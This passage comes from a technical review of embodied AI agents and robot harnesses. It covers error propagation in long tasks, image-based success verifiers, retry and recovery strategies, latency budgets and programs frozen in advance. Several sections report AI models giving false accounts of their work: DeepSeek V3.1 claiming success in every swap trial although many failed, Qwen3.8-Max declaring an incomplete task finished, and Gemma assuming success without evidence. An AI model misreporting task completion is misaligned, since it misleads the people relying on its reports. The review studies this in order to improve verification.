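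In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), an agent finds the conditions under which each skill fails by shifting the skill's starting state in simulation and running the VLA. The agent then writes small controllers that adjust the gripper before the VLA takes over, interrupt a risky movement, or replace the VLA on skills it consistently fails.

### False beliefs in longer tasks

A false belief can cause errors in later steps even when nothing in the scene has changed. These errors are easier to isolate in *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) because tools handle the movement. The model receives first-person images from a simulated world and calls functions that turn the camera, walk to a destination or talk to scripted characters.

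The benchmark has 307 tasks in 11 indoor and outdoor scenes, including a hospital and a petrol station. In one type of task, the agent gets inspection instructions from one character, examines the relevant objects and reports to another character. Each task has 2 to 11 subtasks (4.7 on average), which the evaluator checks separately. The model can make at most 100 decisions per task. Ji and colleagues tested 12 models, and the table gives the results of the top five and the weakest.

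| Model | Tasks completed | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 63.5% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 14.0% | 37.6% |

Models can rank differently on subtasks completed and tasks completed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed more subtasks than GPT-6 Astra but fewer tasks, because it more often left at least one requirement unmet.

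A gap between subtask completion and task success doesn't by itself show that errors spread. Gemini-4-Argon completed 78.9% of subtasks. If subtasks failed independently, it would have completed only about a third of the tasks at that rate. It completed twice that share, so its failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. If its successful runs completed every subtask, its failed runs completed only about 35% of theirs on average. Early errors that spoiled later subtasks would produce this pattern, but so would some tasks being much harder than others.

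Ji and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review all 100 of Gemini-4-Argon's failed runs. It attributed 63 to earlier errors that spread, 15 to faults in the environment or tools, 12 to the agent's mistakes in interacting with the environment, and 10 to direct decision errors. A model's judgement about causes is weaker evidence than an experiment that corrects the first error and reruns the task. GPT-6 Astra had also helped write the tasks and was one of the models tested. The figure of 63 therefore suggests only that spreading errors are common.

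Two runs show how errors spread. In one, Kimi-K3 collected information from a clerk in a kiosk and had to pass it to a man outside. It turned 90 degrees and stated that it had left the kiosk, although its recorded position hadn't changed. Much later, it delivered the report to the clerk instead of the man. In the other run, Qwen3.8-Max failed to get its inspection instructions and went on without them. It submitted a general report that omitted the required details. When the recipient replied that the statement had been recorded, the model declared the task complete.

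Clear failure messages didn't reliably lead to recovery. On 35 tasks, each of six selected models had a failed interaction with a character before obtaining its first required reply. Gemini-4-Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each later obtained a required reply on 17 of the 35 (48.6%), and Kimi-K3 did on 8. These counts measure renewed progress, and a model could still fail the task afterwards. On one of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-6 Astra got path errors, stopped after 12 decisions and correctly reported that it had no answer. Gemini-4-Argon instead walked to a nearby stripe on the pedestrian crossing, which brought it close enough to talk to the character.

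In 314 of 835 failed runs by six models, the model had received every reply it needed, so obtaining the information was only part of the difficulty. On 105 tasks, all six models had these replies by the 40th decision, and each went on to complete between 67% and 84% of those tasks.

Giving the agent a full map at the start helped, especially with a stronger model. GPT-6-Sol's success rate rose from 52.8% to 73.0%, and its average number of decisions fell from 54 to 35. GPT-6-Luna's success rate rose only from 14.0% to 19.2%. The map probably prevents some early errors about location, but it also reduces exploration, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

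Removing the tool that travels to a named place lowered success by 15.0 percentage points for GPT-6-Sol and 9.5 for GPT-6-Luna, even though the agents received the target coordinates instead. Both models also needed more decisions because they had to choose more of the route themselves.

### Where errors enter long tasks

Two other studies examine how agents fail at long tasks, mostly in software. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web browsing, operating systems, databases and one embodied domain, in which two simulated arms move coloured cubes. Both models were released in 2025 and are now well behind the strongest models.

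In the cube domain, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time on the shortest tasks and 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% of the time at the three longer lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96.3% on the shortest tasks to 3.7% on the longest. If each increase in length had added one equally difficult subtask, the product rule would have predicted 86%, 79% and 74% for GPT-5-mini at the longer lengths. The percentages are consistent with nine tasks run three times at each length, so they are imprecise, but such a large shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

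The design of the test probably explains much of the shortfall. The model wrote its whole plan, including the target positions for each gripper, before a simulator ran it. For longer plans, it therefore had to predict where every cube would be after several movements it couldn't observe. Agents that look again between steps don't have to predict as far ahead.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures from all four domains into seven types. They conclude that planning errors and lost information dominate failures on long tasks, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve this. Their study can't settle the second point because it tested two older models. GPT-6 Astra's 92.1% on RoboMME suggests that newer models have at least reduced the memory problem when the whole episode fits in the context.

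*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failed runs back to their origins. An instance of Claude read the full record of each run and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. The runs come from multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote programs, and none is embodied. They were published in two collections in 2025, so the models date from 2025 or earlier.

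In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. The agents reused the false information in 74 of the 95 runs. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the false information. The agent often changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

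These figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and succeeded. No person checked the study's labels either. However, people had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs for a different study, and the origin Claude chose was within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. When the gap was larger, Claude usually placed the origin earlier, often where a wrong assumption entered the plan.

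The harness caused one group of failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels attribute 21 of these 25 failures to another agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

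Both studies find many errors in planning and decisions, but they suggest different remedies. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend better planning and memory. The traced runs suggest that an agent may also need to compare its beliefs with evidence it already has. This check may help a robot less than a software agent. A software agent's record often contains an error message that contradicts its belief, but a robot that leaves a mug behind may never point its camera at it.

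### Modules that share a mistake

A checker can stop a planner's errors from spreading, but it helps less if it fails in the same cases as the planner. Suppose a planner chooses the wrong object in 10% of tasks and a checker normally misses 10% of wrong choices. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the planner's errors, the robot goes after the wrong object in 1% of tasks. If the checker is the same model looking at the same image, it may miss nearly all of the planner's errors, and the rate approaches 10%.

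Wang, Wen and colleagues found an incorrect verification in 44 of the software runs. Some checkers accepted a fact that another agent had made up, and others reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs. A third group checked a solution to the wrong task because the question had changed when one agent passed it to another.

Li and colleagues note that the model that writes a robot program often writes its checks too. If the model treats a closed gripper as a successful grasp, both the program and the checks may contain that error.

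Using a different model to check the planner's work may help, but two models can make the same mistake when they have the same incomplete information. A second camera angle or a measurement of the object's width gives the checker information the planner didn't have. In Claude's assessment, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 software runs. Nobody reran those tasks with such a judge, so the number that would have succeeded is unknown.

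## Checking outcomes and recovering from failure

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the end of a movement and the completion of a task as separate events in order to catch silent failures, such as a gripper closing on empty air. Its verifier checks the scene before and after the movement against the goal, then returns "success", "failure" or "replan". The reliability of that verdict depends on the evidence it is based on.

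### What each kind of check misses

| Check | Evidence about the mug | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own sensors | The gap between the fingers, the force on them, the joint angles | Which object the gripper holds, or anything the robot isn't touching |
| Code on tracked objects | The distance from mug to gripper, the tilt of the mug | Objects hidden from the cameras, or a condition that nobody wrote into the code |
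| A vision-language model judging images | Whether the mug appears to be in the gripper | Contact, small gaps, and events between two frames |
| A person | A look at the scene or a recording | What the camera didn't show, or what happened while nobody was looking |

Combining two checks helps most when each catches failures the other misses, as with the finger gap and the wrist-camera image that Pigey returns after a grasp.

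*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses code to check the positions of tracked objects. GPT-4o first turns an instruction such as "move the pan with the bread to the stove" into conditions, for example that the pan must stay level. A segmentation model marks the relevant parts in images from two depth cameras, and the system reduces them to points, lines and surfaces. GPT-4o then writes a short program that uses their positions to test the conditions, such as whether the pan is within 15 degrees of level. Tracking software keeps updating the points, so the program can run throughout the movement without calling GPT-4o again and can stop the arm before the bread slides out.

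The method depends on a clear view. When Zhou and colleagues removed one of the two cameras in a simulated book-shelving task, average success fell from 65% to 40%. They attribute this partly to hidden objects and partly to errors in the generated code, which treated surfaces as lines.

In simulation, researchers can avoid these limits by reading the exact state of every object. Even that check can be wrong, because somebody has to define what counts as success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of the failed episodes involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

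### How well models judge images

Many systems use a vision-language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, since this needs no code for each new task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The recordings come from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Each model received the instruction and the images and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

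The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes that the model accepts and the share of failures that it detects. A model that always answers "failure" therefore scores 0.5, but its ordinary accuracy can be high when most recordings are failures. A specialized detector called RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on recordings of which 79.7% were failures. On a sample of 30 successes and 30 failures, it labelled 58 of the 60 as failures.

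The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 0.75 and GPT-4o at 0.69. All five detectors trained for the task scored below the general models they were built from, some slightly and others clearly. The benchmark doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

Models did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues also informally read Gemma's reasoning for a small share of its errors and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. One passage about a failed stack ends "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." After a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. This reading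 doesn't establish how common the tendency is.

More reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem, since Gemma reasoned at greater length when it was wrong than when it was right. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone in that comparison, at about three times the cost. Cropping the images worked slightly better. A model first chose the region needed to answer the question, and Gemini then judged only that region. This raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797; it corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong. Contact sensors might improve results further, but the test used only images, although four of the sources had recorded force or sound.

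### What an imperfect verifier buys

A verifier that is wrong about a quarter of the time may sound useless, but it can still make a task much more reliable. Let p be the chance that a step works, s the chance that the verifier accepts a step that worked, and c the chance that it detects a failure. Take p = 0.8 and s = c = 0.77, which matches the best balanced accuracy on FailBench. Out of 1,000 attempts, the expected results are:

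| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Step worked | 616 | 184 |
| Step failed | 46 | 154 |

Suppose the robot tries again after every rejection and moves on after the first acceptance. Its true success rate is then the share of accepted attempts that really worked:

```
P(success) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))
           = 0.616 / (0.616 + 0.046)
           ≈ 0.93
```

Retrying until the verifier accepts an attempt raises the step's success rate from 80% to about 93%. Over ten such steps, the chance of completing the task rises from about 11% to 49%. The robot needs only about 1.5 attempts per step on average, because the verifier accepts 66.2% of attempts.

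Equivalently, checking multiplies the odds of success by s / (1 − c), which is about 3.3 here. If s and c were both 0.60, as for the best model on the assembly tasks, the factor would be only 1.5. Each step would then succeed 86% of the time, and all ten steps would succeed 21% of the time.

Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy of 0.77 can also differ widely. A lenient one might have s = 0.90 and c = 0.64, which gives a success rate of 91% per step and 39% over ten steps. A strict one with the two values swapped gives 96% and 68%, but needs 1.9 attempts per step instead of 1.3. If Gemma's tendency to assume success is typical, real verifiers are closer to the lenient one.

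These figures hold only if the robot can undo every failure. Suppose instead that a quarter of failed grasps knock the mug to the floor and break it. No later attempt can succeed in those cases, so the original verifier raises the step's success rate to only 88%, and a task of ten steps with the same risk succeeds 28% of the time.

If more than about 70% of failures are irreversible, checking and retrying is worse than not checking, because many rejections are false alarms. In the table above, 184 of the 338 rejected attempts (54%) had actually worked. Each false alarm makes the robot repeat a successful grasp, which gives it another chance to break the mug. When an attempt is risky, it therefore makes sense for the robot to respond to a rejection by looking again from another angle before touching anything.

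The formula also assumes that the verifier's errors are independent across attempts. Suppose instead that the lighting makes every verdict wrong in 23% of kitchens, and that every verdict is right in the rest. In the badly lit kitchens, the robot would reject every good grasp and stop only after a bad one. Its overall success rate would be 77%, below the 80% it achieves with no verifier.

The benefit of retrying also depends on each retry having the same chance of success as the first attempt. If the mug is out of reach in one kitchen in five and easy to grasp in the others, the average success rate is still 80%, but repeating the movement doesn't help. Where the mug is out of reach, the robot repeats the movement until the verifier wrongly reports success.

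### Monitoring during the movement

Zhou and colleagues compared their generated code with DoReMi, which frequently queries a vision-language model while the robot moves, and with Inner Monologue, which checks only at the end of each subgoal. A simulated arm with a suction cup had to stack blocks in order within 70 seconds, and at each step it dropped its block with a probability of 0.3.

| Monitor | Success rate | Average time |
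|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67% | Not reported |
| Inner Monologue | 75.00% | 42.8 s |
| DoReMi | 76.67% | 34.2 s |
| Code-as-Monitor | 88.33% | 25.4 s |

Most of the improvement came from having any check at all. The gap between the last two rows is seven episodes out of 60, which could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer when the robot had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area and then stop. Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 75% of episodes and DoReMi in 17%, because a program can count points in a region more easily than a vision-language model can estimate the number of blocks.

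DoReMi loses some time to false alarms. In one stacking episode, it wrongly reported that a green block was no longer on a red one, so the robot repeated a step it had already finished. On a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 40 runs without a monitor, none with DoReMi and 16 with Code-as-Monitor. Zhou and colleagues say DoReMi failed because a teapot's tilt is hard to judge from a single image. The models in this comparison are about two years old, so the gap may have changed.

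Monitoring during a movement matters most when a failure can't be undone. When a robot carries a full mug of coffee, a program that measures the mug's tilt can stop the arm before the coffee spills, while a check after the robot puts the mug down can only detect the spill.

### False reports of success

An agent that decides for itself that a task is finished acts as its own verifier. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports that they had finished with the true state of a simulated home. Four models controlled a mobile robot through tools for looking, moving, grasping and placing. The models first had to put objects on a shelf, then swap a mug and a cube. The swap requires a temporary place for one of the objects because the arm can hold only one at a time.

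The test removed most of the usual reasons for a mistaken report. The simulator described nearby objects to the model in text, and objects attached automatically to the arm when it came close enough. Even so, every model that failed sometimes reported a failure as a success.

| Model | Swap trials | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 320 | 66.2% |
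| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, although about 75 of its swaps had failed. The version tested was heavily compressed, which may have made it less reliable. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so its trials don't show whether it would have reported a failure correctly. Some models also refused to begin a task because they treated it as already completed.

All four models date from 2025, but a newer one, GPT-6 Astra, still has the problem. It ended 25 of its 63 failed RoboMME episodes too early.

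False reports may also have affected later tasks. The harness stored each report in the agent's memory along with the agent's own verdict. Qwen3 Coder's success rate on the swap fell slightly as these records accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled episodes were the cause. They recommend that a person or a separate model check each verdict before the harness stores it. PhyAgentOS is stricter about lessons from failures and keeps a correction for reuse only after it has worked in a later attempt.

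### Retrying, restoring and replanning

Once the verifier has detected a failure, the simplest response is to try again. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AEROS*, using a simulated dumpling-making task in which they made wrapper alignment fail half of the time. Without retries, the robot completed 49 of 100 trials. One retry raised this to 79, close to the 75 expected from two independent attempts. When the robot could also reset the alignment and plan again, it completed all 100.

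A larger experiment removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on making dumplings, clearing a table and fetching an object, with failures injected at rates of 30% to 40%. The full system completed every trial. Average success fell to 94.3% without replanning and to 91.7% without recovery actions. The two reduced versions had identical scores on the first two tasks and differed only on fetching, where success was 100% without replanning and 92% without recovery actions.

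Retrying seems to account for much of the success. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, a fixed plan that ran once from start to finish completed an average of 62% of trials. The version without replanning also kept a fixed plan but could retry and recover, and it reached 94.3%.

These results support the logic of recovery, but they are weaker evidence of how a robot would perform in a real kitchen. AEROS used a rule-based planner with no language model, and it injected failures at random, each independent of the last. The full system still succeeded in 97% of trials when every skill failed 80% of the time, because a retry was as likely to work as the first attempt. But a wet mug that has slipped four times is likely to slip again unless the robot changes its grip or dries the handle.

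Before retrying, the robot can restore the scene so that the next attempt starts fresh, for example by standing the mug upright, opening its gripper and moving its arm clear. BATON's entry conditions do this between subtasks. Engineers can also write recovery branches in advance, such as a branch in a behaviour tree for a failed grasp. Qin and colleagues report 92.7% for a behaviour tree on their three tasks, but their tree had no recovery branches and could only retry, so the result doesn't measure how well such branches work.

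After a failed episode, PhyAgentOS leaves the scene as it is. Its verifier examines the evidence and may write a recovery instruction for the VLA. In 250 episodes of simulated kitchen tasks, this turned 23 of the 206 failures of the VLA π0.5 into successes, raising its success rate from 17.6% to 26.8%. The success rates of two stronger policies rose by 7.2 and 8.4 percentage points.

The verifier in this test ran only after the simulator had registered a failure. The 9.2-point gain therefore doesn't measure how often PhyAgentOS would detect failures unaided, or how often it would interrupt a successful episode by mistake. The rescued episodes also received extra time, and the verifier could overturn a failure verdict it judged wrong. The gain combines these effects with the benefit of the recovery instructions.

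A harness can also try simple responses to failure before more demanding ones. In *MALLVI* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model checks each step a robot arm takes. If a step fails, the system retries it and can rerun only the module that seems to have caused the problem, such as the one that locates objects. If the step keeps failing, the system scans the whole scene again in case something has moved. If that doesn't help, it stops and reports the failure.

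Across eight real tasks with 20 runs each, the arm succeeded in an average of 86.9% of runs with this checker and 61.3% without it. The improvement ranged from 10 percentage points on arithmetic puzzles to 35 on sorting shapes and stacking cups. Removing the checker also removed the recovery steps that depend on it, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Finding another way, asking for help, or stopping

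Sometimes the original method can't work, and the agent needs a different one. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions rather than robot tasks. The agent could search 4,450 functions, and each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When the agent called a function from one solution, the benchmark could disable it and return an explicit message suggesting that the agent try another.

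Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of questions correctly under normal conditions and 41.1% when it needed a backup plan. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the agent was given a list of three functions instead of having to search, disabling one reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly. A robot with a dozen tools is closer to the short-list case, although it rarely gets such a clear explanation when a tool fails. All these models predate the current generation, so the scores show how agents performed in early 2025.

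A person can supply information that no sensor can provide, such as which of two red mugs the user meant, but it is hard to decide when to interrupt them. With the verifier from the worked example, about 4% of steps would end in three rejections in a row. A robot that asked for help at that point would do so in about a third of ten-step tasks, and just over half of its requests would concern a step that had worked. Someone in the room could quickly see that the step had worked, but a remote helper looking through the same camera might be no more certain than the model.

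Stopping is the right response when no method can succeed, such as when a robot is asked to fetch a red mug and the only one is broken. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could recognize such cases by giving them only functions that couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually used them all. Continuing mostly wastes computation for a database agent, but a robot that keeps reaching across a crowded counter may knock something else over with each attempt.

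## Delay and cost when the world keeps moving

Every check, retry and new plan takes time, and the robot's last observation goes out of date while the modules run. Suppose the camera shows the red mug near the edge of the counter, and the model correctly decides to push it back. If the command arrives ten seconds later and somebody has already knocked the mug off, the robot fails even though each module worked correctly. Testing the modules one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem.

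### A budget for one decision

The table below adds up the delay between taking an image and starting to move. The two model-call times are measured averages from *RACaP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one for GPT-5.6-sol running on remote servers and one for a small model trained to copy its decisions. The other times are illustrative.

| Step (seconds) | Remote model | Small local model | Program with no model call |
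|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Memory lookup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model call | 9.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Motion planning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check before moving | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 11.0 | 1.85 | 1.1 |

A mug that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor after 0.43 seconds, so none of the three designs can catch it. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 15 metres during the remote model's decision and 1.5 metres during the program's. If the mug stands on a desk and the robot can hold still, the delay only makes the task longer, by about 110 seconds over ten decisions. But the rest of the kitchen keeps changing while the robot waits; an egg in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking.

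For an object that moves unpredictably at speed v, the error in its position grows with the total delay A. If a grasp tolerates an error of ε, this sets a rough speed limit:

```
position error ≈ v × A
v_max ≈ ε / A
```

With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the limit is about 2 millimetres per second for the remote model and 2 centimetres per second for the program. Prediction helps when the motion is regular, but its error grows with the delay. On a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres per second, a 5% error in the estimated speed puts the hand 5.5 centimetres off after 11 seconds and about half a centimetre off after 1.1 seconds.

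A check before execution can't detect this kind of error if it uses the same old image. In the loop described earlier, the verifier V checks the action against the same context cₜ that the model used to choose it. V needs a new image, taken just before the arm starts, to detect that the mug has moved during the model call. Asynchronous execution, which Wu and colleagues studied in Embo-Harness, hides part of the delay, but each action is still based on an old observation.

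### What a paused simulator hides

A simulator can pause while the model computes. An answer that takes ten seconds then leads to the same result as one that takes half a second, so the success rate doesn't reflect delay.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, ran 54 tasks in two settings. In the Standard setting, the simulator waits between the agent's requests. In the Realtime setting, it keeps running, although computationally heavy tasks run at a fixed fraction of real speed, such as half. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks in the Standard setting and 17 in Realtime. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 15 to 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 10 to 4. All three agents did worse in Realtime, but each made only one attempt per test, so chance may explain part of any single drop.

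Moving objects can still be hard to handle even with pauses. In one Standard task, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch, but all eight failed the task.

The agents also used different methods when the world kept moving. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent label the method used in 1,489 sampled attempts. In the Standard setting, 61% of attempts used direct control, in which the agent sends one short group of movements, looks at the new images or sensor readings, and chooses the next group. In the Realtime setting, 97% of attempts used a program. In 82% of the Realtime attempts, the program ran the control loop itself, so the robot could respond to its sensors without waiting for the model.

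Time pressure may not explain the whole shift between the Standard and Realtime results, because the Realtime tests cover only tasks with moving objects or opponents, while the Standard tests also include many static tasks. A program may work better for a task with a thrown ball even when the simulator waits for the model. Comparing the methods on only the 54 tasks that appear in both sets would separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of task type.

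### Measured times and costs

*RACaP* reports times for two ways of using code, both run with GPT-5.5 on 180 episodes of LIBERO-Pro. In *CaP-X* (2026), a coding agent writes a robot program, runs it, inspects the result and repairs the program during the task. RACaP does its coding before the task. During the task, the model can only choose among six fixed functions, such as picking and placing or inserting, and set their arguments.

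| System | Success rate | Median time per episode | Model calls per episode | Cost per episode | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-X | 13.3% | 845 s | 13.0 | $0.68 | $5.10 |
| RACaP | 45.0% | 380 s | 15.9 | $0.24 | $0.53 |

The last column divides the cost of an episode by the success rate. RACaP made more calls than CaP-X but took less than half the time, probably because choosing a function takes much less output than writing a program. CaP-X also failed more often, which may exaggerate the gap because failed episodes tend to run longer.

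A second comparison avoids that problem. On another set of simulated tasks, RACaP and RATS, a system that also writes code during the task, each succeeded in 11 of 35 episodes after practising there. RACaP took 32.9 seconds per episode and RATS took 90.7. CaP-X's time also varies. Besides the 845 seconds, *RACaP* cites times of 61 to 114 seconds for a CaP-X trial with several rounds of coding.

Reusing saved code can slow an agent down. On LIBERO-Pro, giving RATS a library of functions saved from earlier practice raised its median time from 726 to 954 seconds and cut its success rate from 17.8% to 8.3%. Newly written programs often called the saved functions with the wrong arguments, and the model then had to repair those programs.

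These LIBERO-Pro tests limited each episode to 8,000 simulator steps, so slow reasoning didn't count against any system. In a separate test that measured progress by elapsed time, RACaP had placed a median of three out of seven objects after ten minutes.

Costs can be much higher when a model controls a physical robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot for about $5 per episode, after adjusting the set-up for the delay. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

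Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese article on GPT-6 Astra's effect on the robotics industry, reports that a single call to the model took 18.56 seconds, and that a test of putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. It also reports that the cycle for loading parts on a BMW production line is 37 seconds. Two such calls would use up the whole 37 seconds, leaving no time for the arm to move.

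These figures may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) projects that by late 2027 the top system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one benchmark of physical robots, taking minutes and costing roughly $12 per task. The projection extends a trend of about three months by another twelve, and it comes from a company that evaluates robot models. Even if it is right, a robot that needs minutes for a task may still respond too slowly to a person who steps in front of it.

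### A fast controller under a slow model

One remedy is to run two components at different speeds. A slow model looks at the scene and sets a subgoal, such as "pick up the red mug", then sends a new one if later images show that the situation has changed. A fast learned controller takes in new images several times a second and adjusts the hand. Hi Robot, whose planner keeps sending instructions to a VLA, works this way. The slow model's delay still affects the choice of subgoal, but the hand can follow a mug that someone nudges.

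*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) supports this division. Language models mostly failed when they commanded a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

An agent can also build the fast layer itself. One task in Embodied First Exam is a soccer match in which the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, the agent had a graphics processor, a training library and fast copies of the match. Agents trained a policy by trial and error in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with a trained policy. Without these resources, agents wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 20 matches. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with training and lost 3–13 without it in the paused setting.

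The two versions differed in several ways, including that only one had an example of training in its instructions, so the result doesn't show that speed was decisive. Trained policies also did better when the simulator paused, which suggests that much of the benefit came from better walking.

This design makes movement less flexible. If the mug is wet and the controller was never trained on slippery objects, the slow model can trigger another attempt but can't add a new grip during the task. The controller also keeps pursuing the old subgoal until the slow model replaces it. If the user says "not that one" just after a ten-second call has started, the robot may already be holding the wrong mug when the correction takes effect. Anything that has to stop the arm within a fraction of a second therefore belongs in the fast layer or in the software below it.

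Letting the slow model veto individual movements brings the delay back, because each movement has to wait until its review has finished. Even so, Huxiu reports that having GPT-6 Astra review a VLA's proposed actions raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining the VLA.

### A program written in advance

The other remedy is to do the slow reasoning before the task and save the result as code. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with RAX, which gives a coding agent an instruction, access to the robot's sensors and controls, and a limited number of practice episodes.

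At first, the agent chooses each movement from the images. After it succeeds, it writes a program that makes the same decisions from sensor data. It then tests the program in stages, with a check before and after each movement, and revises any stage that fails. The finished program runs in new scenes without a model choosing each movement.

The program plans its movements for each new scene instead of just replaying the ones that succeeded. For a task with an air fryer, the agent built a geometric model of the fryer, with a fixed body and a sliding drawer. The program fits this model to the depth image of each new scene and uses it to plan where to grip the handle, how far to pull and where to release a banana.

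The saving can be large. On one RAX task, according to the survey by Li and colleagues, the agent spent 17 minutes generating actions for its first success, and the later program needed about 6 seconds per episode. Both times cover only action generation, so a full episode, including the robot's movement, takes longer.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) tests frozen programs on two real robot arms. Claude Opus 5.5 develops a program for each task by writing code, running it on the arms and studying the result. When it doesn't know how to perform a movement, it can ask a person to guide the arms through it. It can also build a simulation to answer a specific question, such as whether a path avoids an obstacle. People may reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. After development, the program's rules stay fixed, but it still computes positions from live camera images.

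Across eight tasks with 30 trials each, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). The weakest program, for packing bread, succeeded in 25 of 30. Mean times ranged from 0.97 minutes for turning a parcel to 2.27 minutes for packing shoes. No agent performed the same tasks with live model calls, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time freezing the programs saved.

Whether the preparation saves time depends on how often the task recurs. The program for plugging in a charger took 2.6 hours to develop and succeeded in all 30 trials. Spread over those trials, the development time adds 5.2 minutes to each, but over 1,000 uses it would add about 9 seconds per use. Direct control may be quicker overall for a user who wants a mug fetched only once.

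A frozen program cannot invent a new response. In an early experiment for *ACE-CaP-0*, the agent refined a charger program entirely in simulation, and the program then failed all 30 real trials. The simulated depth camera worked at close range, where the real one has blind spots, and the program failed at grasping the plug. A model in the loop might have tried another view. The frozen RACaP functions had a similar problem on a new type of robot, where they succeeded in 6 of 35 episodes, while CaP-X, which could write new code, succeeded in 9. That difference could be chance, but RACaP had lost the clear lead it held on LIBERO-Pro.

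Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on a simulated humanoid. It follows AA-Robotics v0.1, the firm's October 2026 test of models controlling physical robot arms. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then uses them in ten new scenes. As a compromise, the model remains available during those scenes and can still change its approach. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor in all ten episodes, but no model got all the laundry into a washing machine.

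RAX instead hands control to the agent when its program can't locate an object or find a workable plan. The program raises an exception, a signal that stops the normal sequence, and the agent looks at the scene, makes an adjustment and can revise the code. This works only for problems that the program detects. In one practice session, the agent added a check for free space before every turn of the robot's base, but only after the robot had hit a cabinet.

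The handover also brings back the delay that the program was meant to remove. The agent has time to work out a new plan for a banana beside an air fryer, but not for a mug sliding off a tray.

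## Which added modules still help a strong model

Most modules add model calls, text or waiting time, so they are worth having only if they raise the success rate enough. That is harder to judge now that a general-purpose model can control a robot arm directly, because some modules were built to make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Several studies from 2026 test which modules still help by adding or removing them one at a time.

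### Two positions

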